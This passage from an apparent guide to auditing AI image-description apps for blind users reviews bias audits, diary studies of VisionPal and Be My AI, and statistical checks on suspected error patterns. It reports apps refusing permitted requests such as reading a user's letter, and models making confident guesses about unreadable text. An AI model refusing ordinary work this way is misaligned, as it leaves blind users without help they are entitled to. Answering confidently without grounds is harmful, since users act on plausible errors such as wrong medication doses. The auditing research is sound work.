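| Distribution | How often each tag occurs for different groups | Foods from richer regions get specific names, while others are just "food" |
| Performance | How accurate the tags are for different groups | Tags are more accurate for objects from richer regions |
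| Perturbation | What happens when one thing in the image changes | The tag "person" disappears when an editor adds an assistive device |
| Internals | What the system relies on inside | The system ignores wheelchair users when it tags a group as "people" |

The charity could adapt the perturbation test by taking real photographs, which requires no editing software and avoids the unnatural images that critics found in MetaIC's tests. It could photograph each of 100 volunteers twice at a bus stop, once on an ordinary chair and once in a wheelchair, in the same pose and clothes. If the captions mention a person in 97 of the ordinary-chair photographs and 82 of the wheelchair photographs, the wheelchair probably makes the model more likely to overlook the person.

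A model could pass this test and still erase wheelchair users. Its captions might mention every person but never a wheelchair, which the charity would find only by counting mentions of wheelchairs as well. The model might also mention wheelchairs in these clear photographs but miss them in members' blurred ones. To detect this, the charity would need to compare accuracy on ordinary pictures. A caption that mentions both the person and the wheelchair might still describe her as "bravely" waiting for a bus, which is a different harm that needs its own test.

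### Audits of newer models

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026), the largest recent audit, tested 15 multimodal models on 200 artificial but realistic images of people at work and in everyday activities. Each model described every image once with a neutral instruction and nine more times with an instruction that each time mentioned a different kind of disability, which gave 1,800 pairs of descriptions per model.

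In their illustration, the neutral instruction produces a description of somebody working at a computer in a tidy office. After the user adds that the person may have a mental health disorder, the same person becomes "withdrawn and tense", and the lighting is a possible sign of emotional strain. An automated judge compared each pair and marked whether the second description had added interpretations that the picture didn't support. Across all 15 models, it had done so in about 44% of pairs, with large differences between models:

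| Model | Added unsupported interpretations | Partly or fully declined to describe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% |
| Grok-4 | 36.8% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.3% | 0.2% |

Gemma-3-4B is downloadable, and the others are commercial. When refusals are excluded, GPT-4o's rate of unsupported interpretations rises only to about 5%, so it seems to have been more restrained even when it answered. But refusing to describe a person because a user has mentioned a disability is also harmful, especially if that user is blind. Open stereotypes were rare, at no more than 4.1% for any model in the table.

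Panda and colleagues also found more speculation about white men than about any other group, and the least about Black women. Their results on pity and inspiration are harder to interpret because they report slightly higher rates for white people but also write that these effects fall disproportionately on Black women.

The instructions may have caused some of the speculation, since asking for a description "considering" a possible disorder seems to invite the model to look for signs of it. The judge was also given only the two texts, so it could have labeled a real detail as speculation if the neutral description had left it out. People with experience of disability checked a sample, and Panda and colleagues report high agreement with the judge. The main limitation for a captioning audit is that the instruction mentioned the disability but the picture didn't show it, so the results don't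 measure how often any of these models leaves out a visible wheelchair.

In *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions*, Glazko and Mankoff (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini and Be My AI each describe a photograph of a non-binary autistic colleague in a suit, then write a story, a professional biography and an introduction for the person. Only one of the twelve responses to the unaltered photograph, Gemini's initial description, got the person's gender right, and most of the others described a woman. None mentioned autism, but that is hardly an error, since autism isn't visible in a photograph. The study shows that these services guess people's gender, but one photograph isn't enough to measure how often.

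The evidence on race is older or narrower. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduced the images that Panda and colleagues used, in which the scene stays much the same while the person's race and gender vary. In descriptions from InstructBLIP, a downloadable model, words such as "prison" and "criminal" were strongly associated with images of Black people, and "tolerant" with images of white people. The list for Black people also includes "successful" and "oppression", so some of the words may come from sentences about discrimination, which an auditor would have to read to find out. *‘We can see a savage’* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) examined captions of archival photographs from exhibitions that put living people on display. These photographs are useful for finding colonial language, but few users will submit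 similar ones.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so the measured evidence is older than the models many people now use.

### Whether captions should name gender, race or disability

These measurements don't settle whether the bus-stop caption should have contained the word "woman". Hanley, Barocas and colleagues found in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) that companies had answered this differently. Facebook's automatic descriptions left out gender but could name race if the system was confident enough. Google removed "man" and "woman" from the labels of its Cloud Vision service in 2020, saying that nobody can infer gender from appearance. Amazon's image service still labelled faces as male or female in April 2021.

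The best argument for naming attributes such as gender and race is equal access. A sighted person sees roughly who is in a photograph at a glance, and research that Hanley and colleagues summarize found that blind people want to know about gender, race and appearance on social networks. Leaving these out can also hide what a picture is about, as in Katzman and colleagues' example of a suffragist march tagged only with "people", "walking" and "street".

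Those who object can reply that a sighted person sees hair, clothes and skin, not an identity. A caption could describe those details and let blind people draw their own conclusions from the same evidence. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed screen reader users who were also Black, Indigenous, people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and so had an interest on both sides. According to Hanley and colleagues, these users generally preferred concrete visual details to identity categories, but thought a category might be worth including when it was central to the photograph.

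The person in the photograph also has a strong objection to being classified by a machine. She never agreed to it, and a wrong guess may reach many listeners who can't check it. Katzman and colleagues add that a label can expose people to violence, surveillance or the loss of a job. Requiring high confidence doesn't remove the problem. Facebook set confidence thresholds of up to 98% for some sensitive words, but a model trained only on the labels "man" and "woman" can assign a wrong label to a non-binary person with very high confidence. Katzman and colleagues treat an apparently perfect score for recognizing gender as a warning sign, because no system can identify everyone's gender correctly from appearance.

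Blind users can answer that sighted people make the same guesses without asking permission, and that leaving out the label doesn't stop listeners from guessing. Facebook's list excluded gender but included "beard" and "jewelry", so listeners could still guess a person's gender, but from less information than a sighted person has.

This reply is convincing for plainly visible things. A caption can mention a wheelchair without guessing anything about its user's health, and leaving it out protects nobody. The reply is weaker for gender, where the caption states an impression as fact. For the bus-stop photograph, "A person with long hair waits in a wheelchair" would give a blind listener most of what a sighted person sees. However, this caption is longer, and some listeners will find it evasive when everyone else in the conversation says "she".

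Whichever rule the charity prefers, it can test whether the app applies it evenly. Zhao and colleagues note that people are more likely to mention race when describing somebody who isn't white, which treats white as the norm. They found that few machine captions included racial or cultural descriptions, but in 10 of 14 such cases the human captions of the same image contained none. The charity could use the app to caption similar photographs of people of different races and count how often the captions mention skin colour or race. If they do so for 12% of Black people and 1% of white people, the app is treating the two groups differently, even if every caption is accurate.

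## Observing image description in daily use

In a test with posed photographs, the charity decides what every picture shows. Its members' own photographs might show things no auditor would have thought to include, such as pill bottles, hotel corridors or bags of salad. A field study collects these photographs along with the app's output, so it can reveal errors under conditions nobody had listed. Apps such as Be My AI let users reply to the first description, so the study also collects the questions people ask.

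### Two weeks with an app built on GPT-4o

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 20 blind and low-vision people who each used a photo description app for two weeks in late 2024. The researchers built the app, VisionPal, because commercial apps gave them no way to collect usage data. It works much like Microsoft's Seeing AI. The user takes a photograph, gets a one-sentence description and can then ask follow-up questions. GPT-4o wrote both the descriptions and the answers. The researchers told it only to give one sentence of useful information and leave out anything obvious to a blind person.

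The participants made 551 diary entries, each with a photograph, its description and any conversation that followed. They also rated their satisfaction and trust from 1 to 5 in 446 entries. They asked 626 follow-up questions across 375 entries.

Three researchers judged accuracy by comparing each description with its photograph. They scored two participants' diaries together to agree on the scoring rules, then divided the rest, and one of them reviewed every score. A description got 3 points if it contained no hallucinations, 2 if it contained one, and 1 if it contained more. For example, if a photograph showed a luggage bin marked 13D and 13F, a description that gave the seat as 12B would get 2. If it also got the colour of a suitcase wrong, it would get 1. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used the broad definition of hallucination but did not deduct points for omissions.

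For each question, the researchers first decided whether the photograph contained the answer. A photograph can show whether a cat is asleep, but not what the cat is feeling. They considered 549 of the 626 questions answerable and sorted the replies by how correct and complete they were.

One strength of the study is that people looked at every photograph instead of relying on an automated judge. But a photograph doesn't always show whether an answer is correct. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould on it. The app reported none, but a friend in the room found some. If the mould wasn't visible in the photograph, a researcher relying on it had no reason to mark the answer as wrong.

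### Accurate descriptions and less accurate answers

The first descriptions averaged 2.91 out of 3. The researchers found that 505 of them had no hallucinations, 41 had one and 4 had more than one, so about 8% contained an error.

The answers to questions were much worse. Of the 549 answerable questions, the app answered 311 (56.6%) correctly and gave true but incomplete answers to 35. Its answers to another 122 (22.2%) contained false information, and it left the remaining 81 unanswered because it refused, failed or ignored them. Of the 468 answers it did give, 26% contained false information.

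Questions about text and graphics caused the most trouble. The figures for other questions in this table follow by subtraction:

| Questions about | Answerable | Answered | Answers with false information | Share of answerable questions | Share of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and graphics | 156 | 118 | 54 | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Anything else | 393 | 350 | 68 | 17.3% | 19.4% |
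| All | 549 | 468 | 122 | 22.2% | 26.1% |

When VisionPal answered a question about text, it was wrong almost half the time. The risk ratio is 45.8% ÷ 19.4%, or about 2.4, so this looks like a systematic error that occurs under a condition users can recognize. Many of the mistakes were in numbers, such as cooking times, temperatures and portions. Some were in medication doses, where the app might report 100 mg as 200 mg.

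Part of the difference may come from how strictly people can judge text. One wrong digit makes a dose wrong, while "blue" is an acceptable answer for many shades. The questions also came from only 20 people, one of whom asked 65 while another asked six. If the people who asked most about text also took the blurriest photographs, the ratio partly reflects that blur.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that the answers were worse than the descriptions because people who rate a model's answers during training may reward a confident, plausible answer over an honest "I'm not sure". The study doesn't test this. A simpler explanation is that a one-sentence description can stick to what is easy to see, such as a box of pasta, while the user then asks about harder details, such as the small print on the back.

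An auditor could test both explanations by sending the same photographs again with the question in the first message. If the model still gives the wrong dose, the small print is probably the problem. If it gives the right dose, something about the conversation caused the error.

### Refusals that varied with the wording

VisionPal refused to answer 59 of the answerable questions. Of these, 28 were about text and 15 about identifying people or objects. The refusals were hard to predict. The app transcribed one participant's letter in full, including details of his salary, but refused to read similar details in another participant's letter. One participant got repeated refusals when she asked about gender or eye colour, while two others easily got descriptions of their own appearance. Another participant got an answer about a man in a photograph after mistyping "describe" as "discord".

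Such refusals are omissions, and they can defeat the purpose of the app. If the app won't read someone's payslip, they have to show it to a sighted person, so the refusal does little to protect their privacy. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also noticed that when text was too unclear to read, the app made confident-sounding guesses instead of refusing, so a user might get a wrong answer about an illegible label.

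An auditor can investigate refusals without using anyone's private papers. The charity could print a letter with an invented name and salary, photograph it once, and ask the app to read it, wording the request 20 different ways. If the app refuses six of the requests, the charity can look for what those six wordings have in common. It should also try each wording a few times, since a single refusal could be due to chance.

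### Comparing GPT-4o with an older captioner

An earlier diary study from the same research programme used an app built on Microsoft's captioning models. According to Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app's descriptions averaged 1.96 out of 3 over 316 entries, and only 101 of them got the top score. Satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for VisionPal. Trust averaged 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.07 for VisionPal when its score of 3.76 out of 5 is converted to that scale.

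The accuracy scores of 1.96 in the earlier study and 2.91 in the later one measure different things, so they don't show that accuracy rose. The earlier study gave a description 3 points if it matched how a person would describe the scene, while the later one required only that it contain nothing false. "A table with some objects on it" could get full marks under the later rule, but probably not under the earlier one. The participants in the two studies also took different photographs, and VisionPal's users could ask about anything the description left out, which may have made them more satisfied.

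Descriptions probably improved, since satisfaction and trust also rose, but nobody can tell from these studies by how much. A fair comparison would require running the old photographs through GPT-4o and having people score both sets of descriptions by the same rule, without knowing which model wrote each one.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also cite an older test in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reading device, recognized every word on printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. This result is more useful for an audit than an average score because it identifies the condition under which the errors occur. The charity could test for this problem in an afternoon with a few bottles and the same labels laid flat.

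### True answers that did not help

Curved surfaces also caused trouble for users of Be My AI. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who tried many angles and distances but still couldn't get a readable picture of a bottle. She was one of 11 blind people who each used the app for five set tasks in a laboratory and then for ten days in their daily lives. The study collected 418 interactions, 55 in the laboratory and 363 in daily life.

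Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues wanted to know how users steer the app towards the answers they need, so they recorded whether participants felt they had reached their goal. They sorted the 363 diary interactions into three groups:

| Group | Interactions | Typical number of turns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 286 | 2 | Successful |
| Short to medium | 53 | 3 | Unsuccessful |
| Long | 24 | 10 or 11 | Mixed |

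Users judged at least 79% of the interactions successful. Failures often happened because the photograph didn't show the text the person needed, although taking more pictures solved 66% of these cases. Sometimes the app wouldn't attempt the task, as when a woman asked for the dimensions of her sofa so she could buy a cover. In other cases it gave wrong information, such as an expiry date of February 2024 for a fresh bag of salad.

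Participants' comments suggest that the answers were often true but unhelpful, though the study didn't measure how often. Be My AI describes the whole photograph before the user can ask anything, and six of the 11 participants considered this a serious limitation. One was looking for her keys and had to listen to a description of everything else. In the diary interactions, the app used a median of 160 words per conversation, and the user 10. The app also gave locations relative to the picture, such as "top left of the image", which doesn't help a blind person know where to reach.

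In a University of Maryland article about the study, Robinson (2026) describes a man frying sausages. He photographed the pan about four times, and the app described the sausages as still pink in places until they were done. He told the researchers that he would have liked advice on how much longer to cook them. Hernisa Kacorri, one of the researchers, told Robinson that better descriptions often turn into longer responses instead of useful answers when the app has no information about what the user wants.

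An auditor who counts only false statements would record no errors for the sausages. Some of these failures are omissions. One participant was searching for her television remote and wanted the app to say that the remote wasn't in the picture. Another photographed a large restaurant menu, and the app repeatedly left out whole sections. In other cases, the description includes the needed fact but gives it too late. The charity could measure this delay by counting the words that come before the fact. If a description of the bus stop mentions the "Stop closed" notice after 120 words, a traveller listening at 180 words a minute waits 40 seconds to hear it.

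Unlike the researchers' scores for VisionPal, the users' judgements of success depend on the users noticing wrong answers. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues report that a few participants accepted wrong answers, mostly about complicated layouts such as microwave controls and washing machine knobs, and these may well have counted as successes. A field study for an audit should record both whether the answer was true and whether it helped, because neither guarantees the other.

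### The 64% figure from assembly tasks

*Lost in Instructions* (Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher error rate, with hallucinations in 64% of AI responses, but this figure comes from a laboratory, not from daily use. Seven blind people each had to assemble a desk organizer and a ring light, and set and then repair a lamp timer and an alarm clock. They used the manufacturers' manuals with whichever tools they preferred, mainly Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT.

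Only one person, a former carpenter assembling the ring light, finished a task correctly without help in the time allowed. The tools described a lock between two parts of the organizer and a slider on the clock, neither of which existed. One tool's instructions included listening for a click that didn't occur.

The 64% shouldn't be compared with VisionPal's 22.2%, partly because Padma Reddy and colleagues define hallucination more broadly. They include replies that didn't address the current step, as when a participant asked how to join panels A and D and got instructions for panel F. Those instructions might have been correct for panel F. The manuals were also hard to use. The alarm clock's manual folded out into six columns in three languages, and the organizer's relied on diagrams.

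Repeated questions can also raise the percentage. Suppose ten people each ask one question. Five get a good answer and stop, while the other five get a bad one, ask three more times and get a bad answer each time. Half of the people got what they needed, but 20 of the 25 responses (80%) were bad. The participants in this study asked repeatedly, which probably raised the percentage in a similar way.

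The study also comes closest to counting unhelpful answers. Even when participants asked for directions they could follow by touch, about 80% of the responses referred to colours, printed labels or figures in the manual. "Press the red button" may be accurate, but a blind person can't follow it. When the researchers gave step-by-step instructions that could be followed by touch, participants needed almost 80% fewer clarifications. The tasks were therefore possible with better instructions, although the researchers already knew the products, whereas the tools had to work from photographs.

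### Errors that professional describers found

Unlike these studies, *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) used professional describers to judge the output, in this case for films. Audio description is a spoken account of what happens on screen, fitted into the pauses in the dialogue. Two describers, one for German and one for Italian, marked errors in short passages from three sources: a human script, a system built on GPT-4o and a system built on two downloadable Qwen models. They didn't know where each passage came from, or that any came from a person.

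| | Human | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per description, German | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Errors per description, Italian | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Average rating, German | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Average rating, Italian | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The ratings run from 1 to 5 stars, but the Italian describer never gave more than four. (The paper gives 4.1 for the German human scripts. That average seems to include 32 passages of translated dialogue that Rios and colleagues meant to leave out, and their star counts give 4.5 without them.)

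The human errors were mostly in grammar and style. The systems made those errors too, but also got the content wrong. By the published counts, the describers marked a wrong action in about a quarter of the GPT-4o descriptions in both languages, compared with 2% or 3% of the human ones. The exact share is uncertain because, when the describers marked some of the passages a second time, they often disagreed with their own earlier decisions about wrong actions (Cohen's kappa was 0.45 for German and 0.26 for Italian).

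Describing films is only loosely comparable to describing photographs, because a film describer has to name characters, follow movement and fit the words into a few seconds. Each system also first described the shots in English and then condensed the result into German or Italian, so some errors may have arisen in the condensing. Because there was only one describer per language, it is unclear whether the systems were worse at Italian or the Italian describer was stricter.

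The describers' list of 24 error types is still useful to an auditor because it includes omissions and vague wording as well as false statements. It also led Rios and colleagues to at least one possible systematic error, in which the systems sometimes used female pronouns for men with long hair.

Missing on-screen text lowered the ratings less than any other error in both languages, while wrong actions had one of the largest effects in German. That makes sense for films, where viewers can usually follow the plot without the on-screen text, but not for a notice that a bus stop is closed. The charity could therefore use the list of errors but not their order of importance.

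### People and situations missing from the diaries

Participants in the diary studies mostly used the apps under easy conditions. Two thirds of VisionPal's entries came from living spaces and about a tenth from travel. With Be My AI, participants were in familiar surroundings in 88% of interactions and weren't in a hurry in 85%. Some avoided using the app on the street because it would distract them from their surroundings. These figures show where people choose to use such apps, but the studies contain little evidence about use by people hurrying in unfamiliar places.

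The VisionPal participants were all experienced with description apps, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues acknowledge that beginners might behave differently. The researchers had also told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, and participants knew that somebody would read their conversations. Both may have kept the riskiest uses out of the diaries. The data come from the end of the year, when some participants were travelling for the holidays.

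VisionPal also isn't for sale, and Be My AI could behave differently even with the same model. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and they may well misread fewer labels. The 34.6% for text is therefore a reason for an auditor of a current app to test text early, not an estimate of what the test will find.

### Why plausible errors go unnoticed

VisionPal's users gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to only 26 of the 446 entries they rated, although the researchers found false information in 122 answers. The comparison is rough, because one entry can contain several wrong answers and 105 entries had no complete survey. Still, it suggests that users believed many of the errors.

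When users did notice an error, it was usually because the answer contradicted what they already knew, like the date on the salad or a price of $699.90 for a dog bed. Sometimes they found out by acting on the answer, like the man who followed VisionPal's answer to the wrong seat on a plane. Sometimes another person corrected it, like the friend who found the mould.

A caption that gives a dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg may trigger none of these warnings. 200 mg is a normal dose for many medicines, nothing happens when the user hears it, and the tablet feels the same either way. Captioning models also favour likely words, so their mistakes tend to sound reasonable. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports research showing that these systems often answer without signs of uncertainty and can't reliably separate well-founded answers from guesses.

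Users may even blame themselves. One woman whom Padma Reddy and colleagues interviewed had repeatedly run her hands over a device, looking for a nonexistent button that the app had described. She said, "you start doubting yourself instead of the instructions".

People also seem to check least where errors are most common. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that participants verified text less often than descriptions or locations, and generally trusted it if it fitted their expectations. One assumed the app would not invent information about what was on a package. In the VisionPal study, text was what the app got wrong most often. Several of the Be My AI users did want a sighted person to confirm answers about medicine labels, but one VisionPal user gradually stopped checking the app's answers after it had been right many times.

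A user can check an answer by asking again. One Be My AI user repeated her questions about colours, especially for black, grey and navy clothes, and trusted the answer if it stayed the same. This works for intermittent errors but is weakest against systematic ones. If the app misreads a label only occasionally, a second reading will probably differ and alert the user, but if it misreads the label every time because the bottle is curved, all the readings will agree.

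Comparing two apps is a better check, but the apps may share an error. Seeing AI and Be My AI, for example, both use models like GPT-4V, GPT-4o's predecessor, according to Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues. When the apps disagree, the user learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. Two of the 15 people Padma Reddy and colleagues interviewed deliberately compared apps. Comparing made them more confident but didn't always get the task done, and some participants gave up when the answers kept conflicting. In the laboratory, the two people who compared tools completed fewer steps correctly than the other five on average, though two people are too few to draw conclusions from.

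Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest that an app could do the comparison itself, by running extra checks in the background or showing alternative answers. That would save the user a lot of work. It would probably help most if the app showed exactly where the answers differ, such as "100 mg or 200 mg", because the user could then ask a pharmacist one precise question. The app would still need to use models that make different mistakes.

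This limits what an auditor can learn from complaints. Suppose an app misreads 50 prices and 50 doses, and the charity's members notice 30 of the wrong prices but only two of the wrong doses. If they report everything they notice, prices will appear to be 15 times as big a problem as doses, although the app misread both equally often. The most dangerous errors may rarely appear in the complaints.

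The charity could get round this by giving its members medicine boxes and letters that a sighted volunteer has already transcribed. Members would photograph them at home, with their usual lighting and angles and any thumbs in the shot, and ask the app to read them. The charity could then check each answer against the transcript. It could also ask members how sure they were of each answer before telling them whether it was correct, to find out which errors they would have acted on.

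## Checking that a suspected error pattern is real

Suppose the charity now has a list of 20 suspected patterns, some from clustering the app's captions and others from testers and members' complaints. One of them is that the app mentions nonexistent handbags when a photograph shows a bus. Any of the 20 could be a coincidence, a mistake by whoever judged the captions, or a side effect of something else in the pictures. The charity can find out through a series of checks, starting with the cheapest. (All the charity's figures here are invented.)

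### Comparing each error with the image

Before counting the reported errors, someone should check them against the photographs to see whether they are real. This is especially important if the errors were found by comparing the model's captions with reference captions, because the reference captions can be wrong.

In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to break detailed human captions into single claims and compare these claims with the output of six captioning models. Two volunteers then looked at the images for 150 sentences that this text-only comparison had marked as contradicting the human caption. They found that 139 (92.7%) were genuine errors. Another 3 sentences were true and the human caption was wrong, and the remaining 8 were ambiguous or concerned something partly hidden.

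This is reassuring about false alarms, at least when the reference captions are long and careful. It doesn't show how many errors the comparison missed. The comparison would usually miss an invented handbag, because people who describe a street rarely write that it contains no handbags, so the reference has nothing for the error to contradict. Hu and colleagues' method leaves a sentence about such a handbag unmatched. In about 100 unmatched sentences from the ends of one model's captions, the volunteers found that 4% were wrong and 8% were true but missing from the reference. Most of the rest were filler. Telling the wrong sentences from the true ones requires checking the image.

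Some cases will remain unclear even with the image. *HalDec-Bench* let annotators answer "unknown", for example when an object was too small to recognize, and excluded those sentences. An auditor should instead calculate the result both with and without the unclear cases. If 40 captions of bus photographs and 32 captions of other photographs seem to mention a handbag that isn't there, but 10 of the 40 and 1 of the 32 are unclear, excluding the unclear cases can noticeably change the risk ratio.

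### Two readers who work separately

One person's judgement isn't enough, because people differ in how strict they are. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested automated judges on claims from AI search tools. Its two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. Three automated judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with the other on 90% to 95%. The two sets of claims differed, which may explain part of the gap, but a study with only one annotator would have given a different impression of the judges.

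The charity should have two readers examine the same photographs and captions without seeing each other's answers. Neither should know that the charity suspects errors in the captions of bus photographs, since a reader who expects a caption to mention a handbag that isn't there may not search the crowd for a real one. The charity should also mix photographs with and without a bus, and report how often the readers agree in each group. Varma and colleagues had only one reader, who checked only images with a bus.

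When the suspected error is a false mention of an object, such as a handbag, the readers only need to check captions that mention it. The charity can find these by searching the text for "handbag", "purse" and "bag". If 150 of 2,000 captions contain one of these words, the readers have 150 captions to check.

There is no such shortcut for misread signs and omissions. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an annotation company check every detail of captions that averaged over 200 words. They paid 12 yuan for a correct caption and 17 for one with errors. At those prices, having one reader check each of 2,000 captions would cost between 24,000 and 34,000 yuan.

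### Testing the pattern on new images

The charity next collects 2,000 photographs that played no part in finding the pattern. They shouldn't come from the same outings as the old ones either, because ten pictures of one bus stop are nearly the same picture. The readers find these errors:

| Photographs | Number | Captions with a false handbag | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bus | 400 | 40 | 10% |
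| Without a bus | 1,600 | 32 | 2% |

The risk ratio is 10% ÷ 2% = 5.0. To find out how much it might owe to chance, the charity calculates

k = exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂))

where a is the number of errors among the n₁ photographs with a bus, and c is the number among the n₂ photographs without one. The 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k. Here the square root is about 0.23 and k is about 1.57, so the interval is about 3.2 to 7.9.

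Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/40 and 1/32, so the number of errors matters much more than the number of photographs. A test with 10,000 photographs but only six errors would still be weak.

The formula also assumes that the photographs are independent. If 20 members took 20 bus photographs each, and one always stands next to a bag shop, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The charity could then draw members at random, with replacement, and recalculate the ratio from all the photographs they took. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios give a fairer interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of automated reviews of scientific papers, resampled whole papers in this way because each paper supplied several comparisons.

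### Allowing for the number of patterns

With 20 patterns on the list, about one would pass this test by chance even if none were real.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% risk of a false result by the number of patterns tested. For 20 patterns, this leaves 0.25% each, so 1.96 in the formula becomes about 3.02. The interval for the handbag pattern widens to about 2.5 to 10.0, which is still statistically significant.

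A weaker pattern might not survive the correction. With 15 errors in the bus photographs instead of 40, the ratio would be about 1.9. Its ordinary interval, 1.03 to 3.4, would just exclude 1, but the corrected interval would run from 0.7 to 4.8 and include 1. The charity should then collect more photographs before claiming that the pattern is real.

The charity can correct for 20 patterns, rather than the thousands of combinations it may have searched earlier, only because the new photographs did not influence the list. It should write the list down before looking at the photographs. If it later tries "bag" instead of "handbag", or "bus stop" instead of "bus", each attempt counts as another pattern to correct for.

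*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured how often an automatic scorer wrongly flagged language models' answers under six kinds of prompt. The largest of the 15 differences between prompts was 32.5 percentage points. On its own, that difference would have had a p-value of about 0.01, which many researchers would accept as evidence of a real difference. After the Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's, the p-value was 0.157, so the difference was no longer statistically significant.

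### How a judge's mistakes change the ratio

Now suppose that the counts of 40 and 32 came from an automated judge, not from people. A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some false handbags, and it raises false alarms about captions that are correct. If the charity knows how often each happens, it can work backwards to the true error rate:

true rate = (judge's rate − false alarm rate) / (share of real errors caught − false alarm rate)

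Epidemiologists have long used this formula for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated judges. The table applies it to the handbags under different assumptions:

| Assumption about the judge | True rate with a bus | True rate without a bus | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10% | 2% | 5.0 |
| Catches 90% of errors, 1% false alarms everywhere | 10.1% | 1.1% | 9.0 |
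| Catches 90% of errors, 9% false alarms with a bus and 1% without | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| Catches 60% of errors with a bus and 90% without, 1% false alarms everywhere | 15.3% | 1.1% | 13.6 |

Even when the judge is equally accurate in both groups, the measured ratio of their error rates is too low because false alarms add about one percentage point to each rate. This hardly changes a rate of 10% but nearly doubles a rate of 1.1%.

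The pattern can disappear once we account for false alarms, where the judge rejects a true statement, if these are more common in captions of bus photographs. If the false alarm rate for the 400 bus captions is 9%, they contain only about five real errors, and the judge adds about 36 false ones. This could easily happen if bus photographs show crowds and the judge overlooks small handbags in them. The judge would still be right about 97% of the time across all 2,000 captions.

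Crayton shows how much such mistakes distort the difference between two groups. If p is the true error rate in a group, f the judge's false alarm rate and m the share of errors it misses, the judge shifts the measured rate by

f × (1 − p) − m × p

When a judge's mistakes shift the measured error rates of two groups by different amounts, the measured difference between the groups is off by the difference between those shifts. The judge with 9% false alarms near buses shifts the rate by about 8.8 points for photographs with a bus and 0.9 points for those without. This accounts for 7.9 points of the apparent 8-point difference.

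Crayton found a case of this in language models' answers rather than in captions. The automatic scorer had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 0.916 out of 1, a result most researchers would consider good. With this scorer, the models appeared to make unsupported claims 9.3 points more often when the prompt expressed confidence in their knowledge. When a second rater judged the same answers, the difference was only 2.3 points and could have been zero. The second rater was another language model, so the study shows that the two can disagree about a comparison, but not which was right.

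The charity therefore needs people to check captions for photographs with and without a bus. Confirming 36 of the 40 suspected errors in the bus photographs would not show how many of the 32 in the other photographs are real.

People should also check some of the captions that the judge accepted, because checking the flagged ones reveals only false alarms, not missed errors. These samples should be random. Crayton's scorer was correct on 96% of the answers it flagged under a neutral prompt in a balanced sample, but on only 67% in a sample that deliberately included difficult cases.

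Checking only a few captions and applying the correction formula may take less work, but it can leave the estimate too imprecise to be useful. Crayton tried this for another comparison, using 48 checked answers per prompt, and got a corrected difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. When the second rater assessed all the answers directly, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

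The correction is even less stable when the judge is poor, because the denominator becomes small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If a judge catches 30% of errors and reports an error rate of 12%, the true error rate is 10% if the judge's false alarm rate is 10%, but only about 5% if its false alarm rate is 11%.

### How reliable automated judges are

Published figures for the accuracy of these judges vary widely. In *HALP* (2026), a study of hallucinations in multimodal models, GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. That leaves only six disagreements, too few to tell whether they cluster around any particular kind of image.

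*Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 100 examples based on aerial and satellite images. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 95% of examples (Cohen's kappa 0.89), Qwen3-Max on 75% (0.50) and Gemini 3 Pro on 67% (0.32). An auditor choosing a judge by reputation could have picked any of the three.

*HalDec-Bench* has the broadest evidence on captions, with about 104,000 sentences that people labelled as correct or incorrect. Each judge gave every sentence a score. The table shows how often a judge would score a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one, where 50% is no better than guessing:

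| Judge | Captions by ShareGPT4V's model | Captions by GPT-4o | Captions by GPT-5 | Captions by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4, 400B | 81.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 73.6% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 52.9% |

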